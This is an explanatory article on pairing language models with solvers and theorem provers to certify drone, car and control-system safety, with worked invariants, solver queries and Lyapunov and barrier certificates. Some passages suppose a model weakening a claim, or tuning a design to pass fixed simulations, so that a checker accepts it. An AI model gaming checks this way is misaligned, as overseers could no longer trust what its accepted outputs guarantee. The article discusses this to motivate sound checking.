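# Language Models with Solvers and Theorem Provers for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems

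## What are learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, solvers and theorem provers?

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, a drone or a chemical plant, uses software to sense and control a physical process. It is learning-enabled if at least one of its components learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, for example a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), the report of a research seminar in Japan, includes Waymo's cars, Amazon's delivery drones and the Da Vinci surgical platform among its examples, and notes that accidents with such systems have already killed people.

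Solvers and theorem provers are programs for establishing mathematical claims, and engineers have long used them to check chips and software. They are now relevant to drones because of language models, which are neural networks that generate text, code or formulas by sampling. Engineers can now have a language model write rules, plans and even proofs for a physical machine, but someone then has to check whether these are correct.

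### From the camera to the motors

A delivery drone, for example, may have to choose its own landing site. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this choice. A small neural network, the learned component, takes a single camera image and assigns a class such as grass, water or person to each part of it. Ordinary geometry code then groups the pixels into regions and works out how large each region is, roughly how flat it is, and which other regions are near it. The result is a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, relations and states built from sensor data. It consists of statements like grass(x) or near_to(x, y), each with a degree of confidence.

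A fixed set of rules uses these statements to compute how hazardous each region is. A region remains a candidate only if the rules never flag it across several consecutive frames and its outline stays stable. The system then chooses among the candidates using a weighted score for factors such as area and distance. The whole process took about a second per frame on a computer small enough for a drone, including 20 milliseconds for the rules. In a complete drone, a planner would then compute a path to the chosen site, and a flight controller would turn that path into commands for the motors. The motors are the actuators, the parts that act on the world. Qian and colleagues tested only the choice of site, using a simulator and recorded simulator images, and did not fly a drone.

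A mistake by the one learned component affects every later step. In one scene, the network labelled the paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as pavement, and the rules then drew valid inferences from these false labels.

A language model can help engineers design a cyber-physical system, or it can make decisions while the system is running. Qian and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 at design time to draft a drone's landing rules from experts' instructions and labelled example scenes. The experts ran each draft, looked at the sites it misjudged and sent back corrections in plain English. Once they were satisfied, they froze the rules, and the drone flies without a language model. A model used during operation picks the landing site or the route itself. One of the baselines in the same experiments worked this way, with a small vision-language model (a language model that also takes images)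 recommending a landing point directly.

The rule-based system found a safe site in 61 of 72 simulated scenarios, and the vision-language model found one in 37. This gap is limited evidence for the rule-based design, because the two systems differ in nearly everything, not only in when they use a language model, and PEACE, a baseline that marks out safe areas in the image, succeeded in 57. No one proved anything about the rules. They run on Scallop, which is a probabilistic rule interpreter, not an SMT solver or theorem prover, and the assurance came from experts looking at examples.

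Researchers tend to favour keeping language models out of direct control of the machine. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want language models and related models to support perception, reasoning and planning instead. The seminar report by Zheng and colleagues lists verified language-model planners for physical systems among its grand challenges, which suggests that nobody has a satisfactory one yet.

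### Why more test flights do not settle the matter

Landing a drone many times, in simulation and then outdoors, cannot test every situation it might face. A drone's state is the information needed to predict its next movement, and even a simple model needs twelve numbers to describe it: three each for position, velocity, tilt and rotation. Trying only ten values of each gives a trillion starting states, which would take about 32 years to simulate at a thousand per second. Because these quantities are continuous, infinitely many values between neighbouring test points would remain untried, and a neural network's output can change abruptly between those points. Wind, light and passers-by add still more situations to test.

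Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2023) centre their research programme on testing, but concede in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* that existing test methods for these systems give no formal assurance. Testing provides evidence about finitely many executions, while verification covers sets of behaviours that may be infinite. Testing still has the advantage that it can exercise the actual machine. Verification works on a mathematical description, which somebody must supply first.

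A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must do or never do. For example, the vague instruction "land gently" could become the specification "whenever the height is zero, the downward speed is zero." This is rather strict, and a specification for a real drone would allow a small downward speed.

The other part is a model of the physical process, usually in the form of differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. Let h be the drone's height in metres and v its downward speed, and suppose that the motors can slow the descent by b metres per second every second. While the drone brakes, h falls at rate v and v falls at rate b:

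h′ = −v,  v′ = −b

While it coasts, h′ is still −v but v′ is zero. Suppose a controller reads h and v every T seconds and selects either coasting or braking. The controller and the moving object together form a hybrid system, a mathematical model that mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. Most machines with a computer inside fit this pattern.

The controller may let the drone coast only if the drone will still have room to stop at the next decision. Stopping from speed v with braking deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, which is two metres when v = 4 m/s and b = 4 m/s². If the controller decides every half second, the drone can sink another two metres before the next decision, so it may coast only at four metres or higher. In general, at height h and with time T between decisions, it may coast only if v² ≤ 2b(h − vT). This condition looks right, but formal tools exist so that engineers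 can prove such conditions instead of trusting how they look.

### How an SMT solver works

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. The formula can involve numbers and other data as well as true-or-false values.

Here is a question small enough to follow by hand. The drone accepts a site if the clearance a around it is at least 3 metres, or, by a stricter rule for crowded places, at least 5. The specification demands at least 3. Does every accepted site satisfy it? To find out, one asks the solver for an accepted site that does not:

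```
not (a ≥ 3)
(a ≥ 3) or (a ≥ 5)
```

Both lines must hold at once. De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, work through the same formula without the drone example. The solver first sets the arithmetic aside by replacing a ≥ 3 with a true-or-false variable p and a ≥ 5 with another, q. This leaves "not p" and "p or q". A SAT solver then searches for truth values that satisfy both, and quickly finds a solution in which p is false and q is true.

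A second component, the theory solver, then translates the search engine's answer back into arithmetic, "a is below 3 and a is at least 5", and detects the contradiction. It sends the search engine a new line, "p or not q", which permanently rules out that combination of truth values. The search engine tries again with three lines instead of two and finds that no truth values fit, so the solver reports that the formula has no solution. Larger formulas may take many rounds, but for a formula of this kind the process always ends, because the formula contains finitely many atomic statements and so allows only finitely many new lines.

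The search engine usually avoids trying every combination of truth values. It picks a value for one variable, works out what that forces on the others, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. In the worst case this still takes exponential time, since n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations. In practice it is much faster, and by 2011 SAT solvers could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The default engine of Z3, one of the best-known SMT solvers, combines this kind of Boolean search with theory solvers.

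A solver gives one of three answers. *Unsat* means that no values make the formula true. *Sat* means that some values do, and the solver can print them. *Unknown* means that the solver stopped without deciding, so it is not evidence for either *sat* or *unsat*. This happens when time runs out or when the formula contains hard arithmetic, such as products of variables or trigonometric functions.

To prove a safety claim with a solver, users give it the claim's negation. The solver searches for one set of values that satisfies a formula, and a claim holds for all values exactly when no values satisfy its negation. An answer of unsat therefore proves the claim. In the clearance example, this proof covers every real number a, including the infinitely many that no test would try. If the claim is false, the solver can return a counterexample. Suppose someone had typed 2 where the stricter rule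 needs 5. The formula would then be satisfiable, and the solver could return a = 2, a site that the drone would accept and the specification forbids.

### Invariants, or how to cover all future time

A single formula about clearance doesn't describe how a drone moves over time. Barrett and Tinelli describe the usual way to model this in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a handbook chapter that shares its title with the article by de Moura and Bjørner. Engineers write one formula that is true of the system's initial states and another that relates each state to its possible successors. They can then use the solver to search for an initial state followed by ten legal steps that end in a violation. If the result is sat, the system has a bug, and the solution gives the full path to it. An unsat result rules out a bug at exactly ten steps, so engineers have to run a new query to check eleven.

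To get past this, one needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every later step or motion of the system preserves. Barrett and Tinelli use the word more broadly, for any property true in all the states the system can reach, but proofs need the narrower sense. For example, the drone's specification, "Whenever the height is zero, the speed is zero", may well be true in every state that a careful controller reaches, but the drone's motion does not always preserve it. A drone one metre up and falling at 100 metres per second satisfies it, since the height is not zero, and violates it a moment later on reaching the ground. The specification is therefore too weak to be proved by itself, and someone has to find a stronger condition that the system does preserve.

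Here the stronger condition is v² ≤ 2bh, which amounts to saying that the drone still has room to stop. Suppose it holds when the descent begins. While the drone brakes, the quantity 2bh − v² changes at the rate

2b·(−v) − 2v·(−b) = −2bv + 2bv = 0

so it stays exactly where it was, and if it was not negative before, it never becomes negative. While the drone coasts, the controller's rule has already set aside enough height for the next T seconds. And at height zero the condition reads v² ≤ 0, so the speed is zero, as the specification demands. A few lines of algebra have covered every descent of every length, from every starting point that satisfies the condition, for every positive b. They cover it in the model, that is. The equations contain no wind and no faulty altimeter.

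The condition was routine to check but hard to think of. For realistic systems, finding one can be very difficult, which is one reason people would like a language model to suggest candidates.

### What a theorem prover adds

An SMT solver can confirm that −2bv + 2bv is zero for all b and v. But the argument about the braking drone also used the calculus theorem that a quantity whose rate of change is zero throughout an interval stays constant over that interval. This theorem is about functions, and it cannot be stated in the usual SMT theories, which deal with numbers, arrays and strings of bits.

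Theorem provers have more expressive logics than solvers. In common ones such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, a user can define derivatives, infinite sets or a whole programming language, and state theorems about all functions of some type. According to Barrett and Tinelli, the more a logic can express, the less a machine can decide in it unaided. The user therefore normally has to build a proof instead of getting an answer within seconds, and the theorem prover checks each step against a fixed list of rules.

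Most people use tactics, small programs that turn a goal into simpler goals, rather than apply those rules one at a time. Suppose the goal is to prove that the drone's condition still holds after any number of control decisions. An induction tactic splits this into two goals: the condition holds before the first decision, and if it holds before one decision, it holds before the next. A rewriting tactic unfolds the definitions, and an arithmetic tactic may prove what remains. When a tactic fails, the user has to supply an intermediate lemma or try another approach. Providing this guidance has traditionally been the main burden of theorem proving. It requires people who know both the subject and the prover, and they may spend hours proving facts that take half a line in a textbook.

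What they get for it is a very small base of trust. Tactics can be long and complicated and full of bugs, and it does not matter much, because every step they produce must pass through the kernel, the small part of the prover that applies the basic rules. A buggy tactic produces a step that the kernel rejects. In some provers this core has fewer than a thousand lines of code, short enough for a person to read through. (Not every prover has such a core. PVS, for one, does without.)

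Solvers and theorem provers overlap. De Moura and Bjørner note that theorem provers such as PVS and ACL2 have long used automatic decision procedures for routine lemmas. The announced next version of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, is based on higher-order logic with dependent types, the kind of logic that Lean and Rocq use (SMT-LIB, 2026).

### Soundness, completeness and certificates

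A checker, meaning any formal tool that decides whether to accept a claim, is sound if it never accepts a false claim and complete if it accepts every true claim that its language can express. Either property is trivial to get without the other, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness matters far more for safety, and a sound but incomplete tool returns "unknown" when it would otherwise have to guess. Both properties describe the method on paper, and programmers occasionally find bugs in the code that implements it, including in theorem prover kernels.

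Soundness leads to a very useful idea, the certificate, which is an object that one can check without trusting whoever produced it. The condition v² ≤ 2bh is a certificate for the braking drone. We can check its algebra in the same way whether it came from a professor, a search program or a guess. A formal proof is also a certificate, and so are the values that a solver prints with the answer sat. The answer unsat comes with no such values, but Barrett and Tinelli describe solvers that can write out a proof instead, which a separate, simpler program can check.

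The seminar report by Zheng and colleagues draws the corresponding distinction for AI, between a system that produces certificates and one that is itself certified. Nobody knows how to certify a large language model in general, but we can use the certificates it produces without certifying the model.

### What a language model does when it writes a formula

A language model produces a formula the same way it produces a sentence. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, a symbol or a piece of one), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the tokens are drawn by chance, the model may give different answers to the same question. Training on large amounts of mathematics and code makes correct formulas more probable, often much more. But generating a formula this way does not check whether it is true, and the model generates its explanation of the formula by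 the same process. Zheng and colleagues note that machine-written specifications can be plausible without being correct.

The errors can be hard to see for this reason. Suppose a model, asked for the drone's invariant, writes v ≤ 2bh. The letters are right and in the right order, but the v should be squared. A careful engineer might notice that the units don't match. With b = 4, a height of one metre and a speed of 8 metres per second, the condition holds, but the drone needs eight metres to stop and has only one.

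## Why should a language model propose and a formal tool decide?

A solver would catch the missing square. If an engineer asks it for a height and a speed that satisfy v ≤ 2bh but leave the drone too little room to stop, it returns a case like the one above, even if nobody has noticed that the units don't match. Ruzica Piskac, a computer scientist at Yale, argued for this arrangement more generally in a keynote at Shonan Meeting 235, a March 2026 seminar in Japan. According to the seminar report by Zheng and colleagues, she said that language models offer broad exploration and creative hypotheses, while solvers and theorem provers provide rigorous grounding. On this view, combining them could make reasoning about learning-enabled cyber-physical systems both scalable and trustworthy.

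The report's summary of the keynote is short and leaves most of the argument implicit. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. For many questions about a machine, an answer is much harder to find than to check.
2. A language model produces correct answers often enough to be worth asking, along with wrong ones that look just as good.
3. The checker is sound, so it never accepts a false claim.
4. The claim that the checker receives says what the engineers mean, and the mathematical model behind it is close enough to the real machine.

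Engineers can rely on whatever the checker accepts, however unreliable the language model is. The model's quality affects only whether it produces an acceptable answer and how soon.

How much a language model helps the search varies by task. Participants at the seminar said they could not explain why language models' invariants succeed on some problems and fail on others, and asked for benchmarks that compare model-assisted work with experts working alone.

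The weakest premise is probably that the formula captures the intended meaning, since no solver can compare a formula with an intention. Checkers can also contain bugs or run out of time.

The agenda paper by Zheng and colleagues, which grew out of the same seminar, recommends keeping language models outside the trusted computing base (the set of components whose failure could let an error through) and keeping the checker inside it small. The proposing side can then use anything that improves the guesses. For example, a learned similarity measure can retrieve old specifications that resemble a new requirement. Nobody has to prove that the measure is good, because a bad match only leads to a failed attempt.

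The alternative, certifying the language model itself, is a long way off. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University told the seminar that current verification methods can analyse neural networks with around 100 million parameters, and that researchers have mostly applied them to image classifiers. He suggested small open language models, such as one with 135 million parameters and one with a billion, as a realistic next target. Even with much better tools, someone would still have to formally define what it means for a general-purpose model to answer correctly.

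### Untrusted producers before language models

This idea is much older than language models, and the agenda paper cites two precedents. One is translation validation. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Compilers are long and complicated, so proving that one translates every possible program correctly takes an enormous amount of work. Translation validation instead checks each output against its source.

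Suppose a compiler has replaced "multiply x by 8" with "shift the bits of x three places to the left". A solver can search for a 32-bit number on which the two differ, and it reports that there is none. Now suppose the compiler has also replaced "divide x by 2" with "shift the bits of x one place to the right". These agree for most numbers, but in the programming language C, dividing −1 by 2 gives 0, while the usual shift for signed numbers gives −1. The solver returns x = −1, and the checker rejects that translation without anyone having to find the compiler's bug first.

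The other precedent, proof-carrying code, is a method for safely running programs from untrusted sources. The producer attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof. The check protects the recipient from malicious producers as well as incompetent ones.

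A language model can draft an invariant, a translation or a proof on request, whereas a compiler only translates programs. Because a good compiler is almost always right, a tool that checks its output can simply reject the occasional error. A language model may be wrong on most of its attempts, so rejection is normal and much depends on what happens after it.

### One loop in full

In a propose-check-refine loop (the "check" step is called "verify" in the agenda paper), the language model uses the rejection to make its next proposal. Here is an invented example small enough to follow by hand.

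A car approaches a stationary lorry. It can brake at 5 m/s², so from a speed of v metres per second it stops in v²/10 metres. An engineer wants a simple rule for the gap at which the car must start braking, and a language model suggests 2v metres. This is the two-second rule that many drivers learn, so it is a sensible guess. The engineer gives the solver the negation of the safety claim, which asks for a speed at which the car needs more room than it has:

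```
v ≥ 0
v²/10 > 2v
```

The solver returns *sat* with v = 30. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap is 60 metres and the stopping distance is 90 metres, so the car would hit the lorry at about 62 km/h.

The engineer's software puts this counterexample into the next prompt. The model might now suggest 3v, which gives exactly 90 metres at 30 m/s and so repairs the one case in the prompt. The solver then returns v = 40, where the gap is 120 metres and the car needs 160. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so any fixed multiple of v will be too small at some speed. The solver's counterexamples are only numbers, and the model or the engineer has to infer this general fact from them. On the third attempt the model suggests v²/10 + 2, the stopping distance plus a two-metre margin. No speed makes v²/10 greater than v²/10 + 2, so the solver returns *unsat* and the rule passes for every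 speed.

The model could also have passed by keeping the original rule of 2v metres and adding a speed limit of 20 m/s (72 km/h), since the rule is correct up to that speed. That limit might be acceptable in a town but useless on a motorway. Weakening a claim is often the easiest way to get it accepted, so a loop like this needs someone to decide which parts of the claim the model may change.

The accepted rule also leaves out the reaction time of the driver or the computer. With a one-second delay, the car needs 120 metres at 30 m/s, but the rule provides only 92. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a problem statement that omits the delay.

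A counterexample is more helpful than most rejections. A theorem prover may return the goal that it could not prove, and a type checker may return the line where two kinds of data do not match, but tools often return much less information. The seminar report describes current verifier outputs as sparse and binary, which makes them hard to use as a reward in training, because a model learns little about what to try instead from repeated rejections alone.

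Some systems that combine a language model with a solver divide the work differently. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, argued for the combination more than a year before the seminar, on much the same grounds: language models are flexible but unreliable, and formal tools are rigorous but hard to use. In their worked example, a user wants a day on which David, Emma and Alex can all meet. The model translates the request into constraints, and Z3 finds a day that satisfies them, but no formal tool checks the translation. The model's first translation stated when each person was free but omitted that they were busy on the other days, so Z3 could choose a day that Emma had not offered. Zhang and colleagues suggest using generated tests and other language models as critics, which should catch some of these errors but cannot give the guarantee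 that the braking rule received.

### What many attempts buy, and what soundness buys

The braking rule took three attempts. Suppose that on a harder problem each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.57. Twenty-two attempts would raise it to 0.90. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a model that is usually wrong can still be useful when a checker can identify a correct attempt. Without the checker, the engineer has eight candidates and no way to tell which, if any, is right.

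The independence assumption is optimistic, because samples from the same model on the same problem tend to share their mistakes. For example, the model might succeed with probability 0.2 per attempt on half the problems and never on the rest. The average is still 0.1, but eight attempts now solve a random problem with probability 0.42, and no number of attempts can raise that above 0.5. If all eight samples are copies of the same idea, they are no more likely to succeed than one. Feedback also breaks independence, but it usually helps, since a model that has been shown the failure at v = 30 is less likely to suggest 2v again.

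Suppose a good but fallible judge, such as an experienced reviewer, a set of tests or a second language model, replaces the sound checker. Suppose also, again for illustration, that 5% of proposals are right, and that the judge accepts 60% of the right ones and only 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge accepts 30 of the 50 right ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones. Only about 61% of the 49 accepted proposals are right.

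Even a 2% error rate does this much damage because wrong proposals are so common. On a harder problem, where only 1% of proposals are right, only 23% of those the same judge accepted would be right. A sound checker would be preferable even if it accepted far fewer of the right proposals. If it accepted only a fifth of them and none of the wrong ones, the engineer would get ten answers from the first thousand proposals and could rely on all ten.

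Repeated search widens the gap between a fallible judge and a sound checker. If a controller is unsafe, every proposed argument for its safety is wrong. A judge that accepts about 2% of wrong arguments, with independent errors, has an 87% chance of accepting at least one in a hundred proposals. The broad exploration that makes language models attractive is therefore also an effective way to find the judge's mistakes. A sound checker rejects all hundred proposals, and the controller stays unapproved.

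### Randomized reductions

In her keynote, Piskac also described work in which a language model explores and a symbolic tool checks, but for mathematical functions rather than machines. A randomized self-reduction is an equation that gives a function's value at one point from its values at other, randomly chosen points. For f(x) = 7x, one such equation is f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), for any r. This equation is useful when a program for f is wrong on a few inputs, including the x someone needs. They can choose r at random and run the program on x + r and on r. The program is probably right on both, and if it is, subtracting the second result from the first gives the correct f(x).

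Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined these reductions in 1984, and for the next forty years experts had to derive them by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues, including Goldwasser and Piskac, automated the search in *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) with a program called Bitween. The basic version uses no language model. It evaluates a function at points from a fixed set, such as x + r, x − r and x·r, and uses regression to find an equation that relates the values. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, it found what is apparently the first known reduction, using only fifteen random samples.

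In the agentic version, a language model proposes points to evaluate beyond those on the fixed menu. For the function e^(x²), the fixed menu yields nothing, but the agentic version added the point √(x² + y²), which works because e^(x²) times e^(y²) equals e^(x²+y²). SymPy, a computer algebra library, checks each proposed equation by trying to simplify the difference between its two sides to zero. Any leftover expression goes back to the model. It is often the missing term, so the model can subtract it and finish the equation.

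Erata and colleagues tried this on 80 functions, using language models from 2025. The basic version with its best regression method found reductions for 43 of them, and the agentic version with Claude Opus 4.1 found reductions for 64. They also ran each language model without the regression and checking tools. The arrows in this table go from the results without those tools to the results with them:

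| Language model | Functions with a reduction | Reductions found | Equations that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% → 59% | 170 → 157 | 112 → 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% → 66% | 191 → 293 | 153 → 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64% → 80% | 250 → 793 | 172 → 26 |

The numbers in the last column fall partly because a model with access to the check can drop whatever fails before it answers. The rise in reductions found is more informative. With the tools, Claude Opus 4.1 found three times as many reductions but used roughly three times as many tokens. However, the tools included the regression program as well as the check, and the researchers describe regression as the main means of discovery, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from checking. GPT-OSS-120B used the tools less than the other models and did slightly worse with them than without.

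SymPy's check is also weaker than a theorem prover's. Its simplifier is a large body of code with no small kernel to check its results, so a bug could let a false equation pass. It may also fail to simplify a true equation to zero, which counts as a failure for that equation. Passing the check also did not mean that an equation was useful. Of the 1,628 equations from Claude Opus 4.1 that passed, more than half were trivial, redundant or not reductions, and people had to filter them out by hand.

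### Would a good enough model need a checker?

Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, but OpenAI's recent mathematics release suggests that they still need a checker. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model to which it had given roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

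The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

People had flagged seventeen of the 722 manuscripts by the second day, and more may follow. That is a little over 2%, which is impressive for research mathematics and gives some support to the view that checkers will become unnecessary. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and that he is worried about the results without Lean proofs. The three withdrawn manuscripts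 show that a model capable of research mathematics can still get a sign wrong and build two more papers on the mistake, though it is unclear whether they had Lean versions, so they are not evidence that Lean would have caught the error. A wrong sign in a controller's equations can make a vehicle accelerate instead of brake.

Stronger models also make formal proofs cheaper. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If that is typical, a certificate adds about a fifth to the time. For a batch of ten earlier results, the model that had found the arguments also wrote the Lean proofs, according to an OpenAI statement that thezvi,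 in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes. So the better the model, the weaker the excuse for leaving the certificate out. (Having one does not settle everything: a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.)

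Even if a future model were wrong only once in ten thousand answers, someone would have to establish that rate. If errors are independent, supporting the claim with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 answers without a mistake, and a checker or a great many experts would have to confirm that every answer is right. Engineers also tend to ask unusual questions, and the measured rate would apply only to questions like those in the sample, whereas a certificate applies to the particular answer an engineer receives.

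### Simulators and tests as judges

A different difficulty, raised by Johnson's talk at the seminar, is that engineers already have many ways to check a proposal without a solver. He argued that with AI agents such as Claude Code, a single engineer could now plausibly prototype a whole simple quadcopter, including its frame, circuit boards, embedded software and controller. His live examples included circuit board layouts and simulations of power regulators. He said this works wherever there is an oracle, meaning anything that can evaluate whether a result is correct. His examples of oracles include formal checks, parsing, simulation and differential testing, which runs two versions of something on the same inputs and compares the results.

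He is surely right that these are useful, and for most of the work on a quadcopter nobody would wait for a theorem. All of them are good at rejecting things. They differ in what an engineer may conclude when a proposal passes:

| Oracle | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Parser or basic type checker | The text is not a valid program or formula | The text is valid, though it may be valid nonsense |
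| Simulation | The design fails in the simulator under those conditions | The design succeeds in the simulator on those runs |
| Differential testing | The two versions disagree, so at most one is right on that input | The two versions agree on the inputs tried, and may share an error |
| Sound solver or theorem prover | With a counterexample, the claim is false; without one, perhaps only that the proof failed | The claim is true in every case that the formal statement covers |

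The rule that the car should start braking 2v metres from the lorry passes simulations at 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, though with no margin at 20 m/s. A simulation at 25 m/s would expose the problem just as well as the solver did, but someone would have to think of trying that speed, which the solver doesn't require. A language model that keeps revising its design until it passes a fixed set of simulations is also searching with an imperfect test. The arithmetic above suggests the consequences, and the design may end up working in those simulations and few other situations.

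However, one successful test is enough to prove that something can happen. Tevfik Bultan of the University of California, Santa Barbara described systems in which language models write inputs meant to trigger security flaws in software, while program analysis supplies the facts. If an input triggers the flaw, the flaw exists, and no theorem prover is needed. Safety claims are usually claims that something can never happen, which is why test flights alone could not settle whether the drone was safe.

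Tests also supply measurements that a solver cannot. The braking argument depends on the figure of 5 m/s², which somebody has to measure with real tyres on a real road. In the agenda paper by Zheng and colleagues, testing also sets the thresholds at which a runtime monitor, a program that watches the machine as it operates, should intervene. Formal analysis can establish which condition to watch, but the exact number often has to come from experiments near the point of failure, and the paper states explicitly that such numbers are not formal guarantees.

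It makes sense to run the fast oracles first, since there is no point in giving a solver a formula that does not parse or a rule that crashes the simulated car on its first run. That leaves Johnson's question to the seminar of how a buyer, such as a government agency, can assure itself about a machine that AI agents designed. If the manufacturer supplies only a list of passed simulations, the buyer has to trust its choice of scenarios. If the manufacturer supplies a proof, the buyer can rerun the check without trusting the manufacturer or its agents, but still has to read the formal statement and measure the brakes.

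## How does a solver certify a stability or safety function that a language model guessed?

The drone's condition v² ≤ 2bh and the car's braking rule can be found with school algebra. Control engineers ask similar questions about machines whose equations nobody can solve by hand, such as whether a robot arm returns to its position after a knock, or whether the pressure in a reactor can leave its permitted range. The certificate for such a property is usually a single function of the machine's state. Language models are fairly good at guessing these functions, and a solver can often accept or refute a guess within seconds.

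### Stability: a quantity that can only fall

Let the state x of a system, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, change according to x′ = f(x). We measure the state from a resting point, so f(0) = 0. The resting point is stable if the system stays as near to it as we like whenever it starts near enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it over time.

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove this without solving the equations. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, and it must meet three conditions in a region around the resting point:

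- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- V′(x) ≤ 0 for every x. To prove asymptotic stability, V′(x) < 0 for every x except 0.

Here V′ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The chain rule gives V′ as the sum of the slope of V in each variable times that variable's rate of change. This formula depends only on the current state, so finding its sign doesn't require simulating a trajectory.

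The conditions are enough to keep the system near its resting point. V is positive everywhere on a small circle around that point, so its lowest value on the circle, m, is also positive. V is nearly zero close to the resting point, so the system can start inside the circle at a state where V is below m. It can never leave, because V never rises and crossing the circle would require V to reach at least m.

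If V′ is strictly negative away from the resting point, V keeps falling. V cannot level off at a positive value. If it did, the system would stay at least a certain distance from the resting point, where V falls at no less than some fixed rate, so V would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. So V tends to zero and the system approaches the resting point. Extending this proof to every starting state, not only nearby ones, also requires V to grow without limit in every direction, a property called radial unboundedness.

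### Safety: a line that the system cannot cross

A patrol drone never settles anywhere, but it still has to keep away from certain states. For this engineers use a barrier certificate. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, define it as a function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system may start.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B′(x) < 0 for every state where B(x) = 0.

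A system that started safely and later became unsafe would have to cross the boundary where B is zero, taking B from zero or below to a positive value. At the last moment when B was zero before becoming positive, B could not be falling. The third condition requires it to be falling there, so the system never crosses, however long it runs. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the third condition is that B never increases from one step to the next.

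The strict inequality matters because a condition with ≤ in place of < can hold even when the system crosses the boundary. For example, if a point moves steadily to the right, with x′ = 1, and B = x³, then B′ = 3x² = 0 at the boundary x = 0, yet the point crosses it. Strictness also rules out some good certificates. The drone's condition corresponds to B = v² − 2bh, and B′ is exactly zero while the drone brakes. That condition is a valid invariant, but justifying it requires a different theorem.

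### Two guesses for a weight on a spring

Suppose a weight on a spring moves through a thick liquid. Let x be its distance from the resting position and y its velocity. With suitable units, its equations are

x′ = y,  y′ = −x − y

The spring pulls the weight back and the liquid slows it down. Anyone can see that it will come to rest, which makes it a good test of the method. A natural guess is V = x² + y², which is proportional to the energy. Its rate of change is

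V′ = 2x·y + 2y·(−x − y) = −2y²

The solver receives the negation of each condition. For V > 0, the query is

```
(x ≠ 0) or (y ≠ 0)
x² + y² ≤ 0
```

and for V′ < 0 it is

```
(x ≠ 0) or (y ≠ 0)
2x·y + 2y·(−x − y) ≥ 0
```

The solver returns *unsat* for the query about V and *sat* for the query about V′, for example with x = 1 and y = 0. At that point the weight is at the end of its swing and stands still for an instant, so the liquid takes no energy from it and V is not falling.

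The counterexample refutes the certificate but does not show that the spring is unstable. The function x² + y² still proves ordinary stability, because its derivative V′ = −2y² is never positive. A control engineer could also use it to prove the stronger claim, asymptotic stability, with LaSalle's invariance principle. That requires showing that the weight cannot remain in states where V′ is zero, except at equilibrium.

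A better guess is V = 3x² + 2xy + 2y². The two queries are now

```
(x ≠ 0) or (y ≠ 0)
3x² + 2xy + 2y² ≤ 0
```

and

```
(x ≠ 0) or (y ≠ 0)
6x·y + 2(y·y + x·(−x − y)) + 4y·(−x − y) ≥ 0
```

The long expression simplifies to −2x² − 2y², so both queries are *unsat*. This V also grows without limit in every direction, so the weight comes to rest from every starting state.

### Where the guesses came from before

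Once someone has written down V, the solver only has to look for one bad state. Finding V means searching through functions for one that has no bad state at all. For linear systems like the spring there is a recipe. Write V = ax² + bxy + cy², which gives

V′ = −bx² + (2a − b − 2c)xy + (b − 2c)y²

This equals −2x² − 2y² when b = 2, c = 2 and a = 3. These values can be found in that order without a language model.

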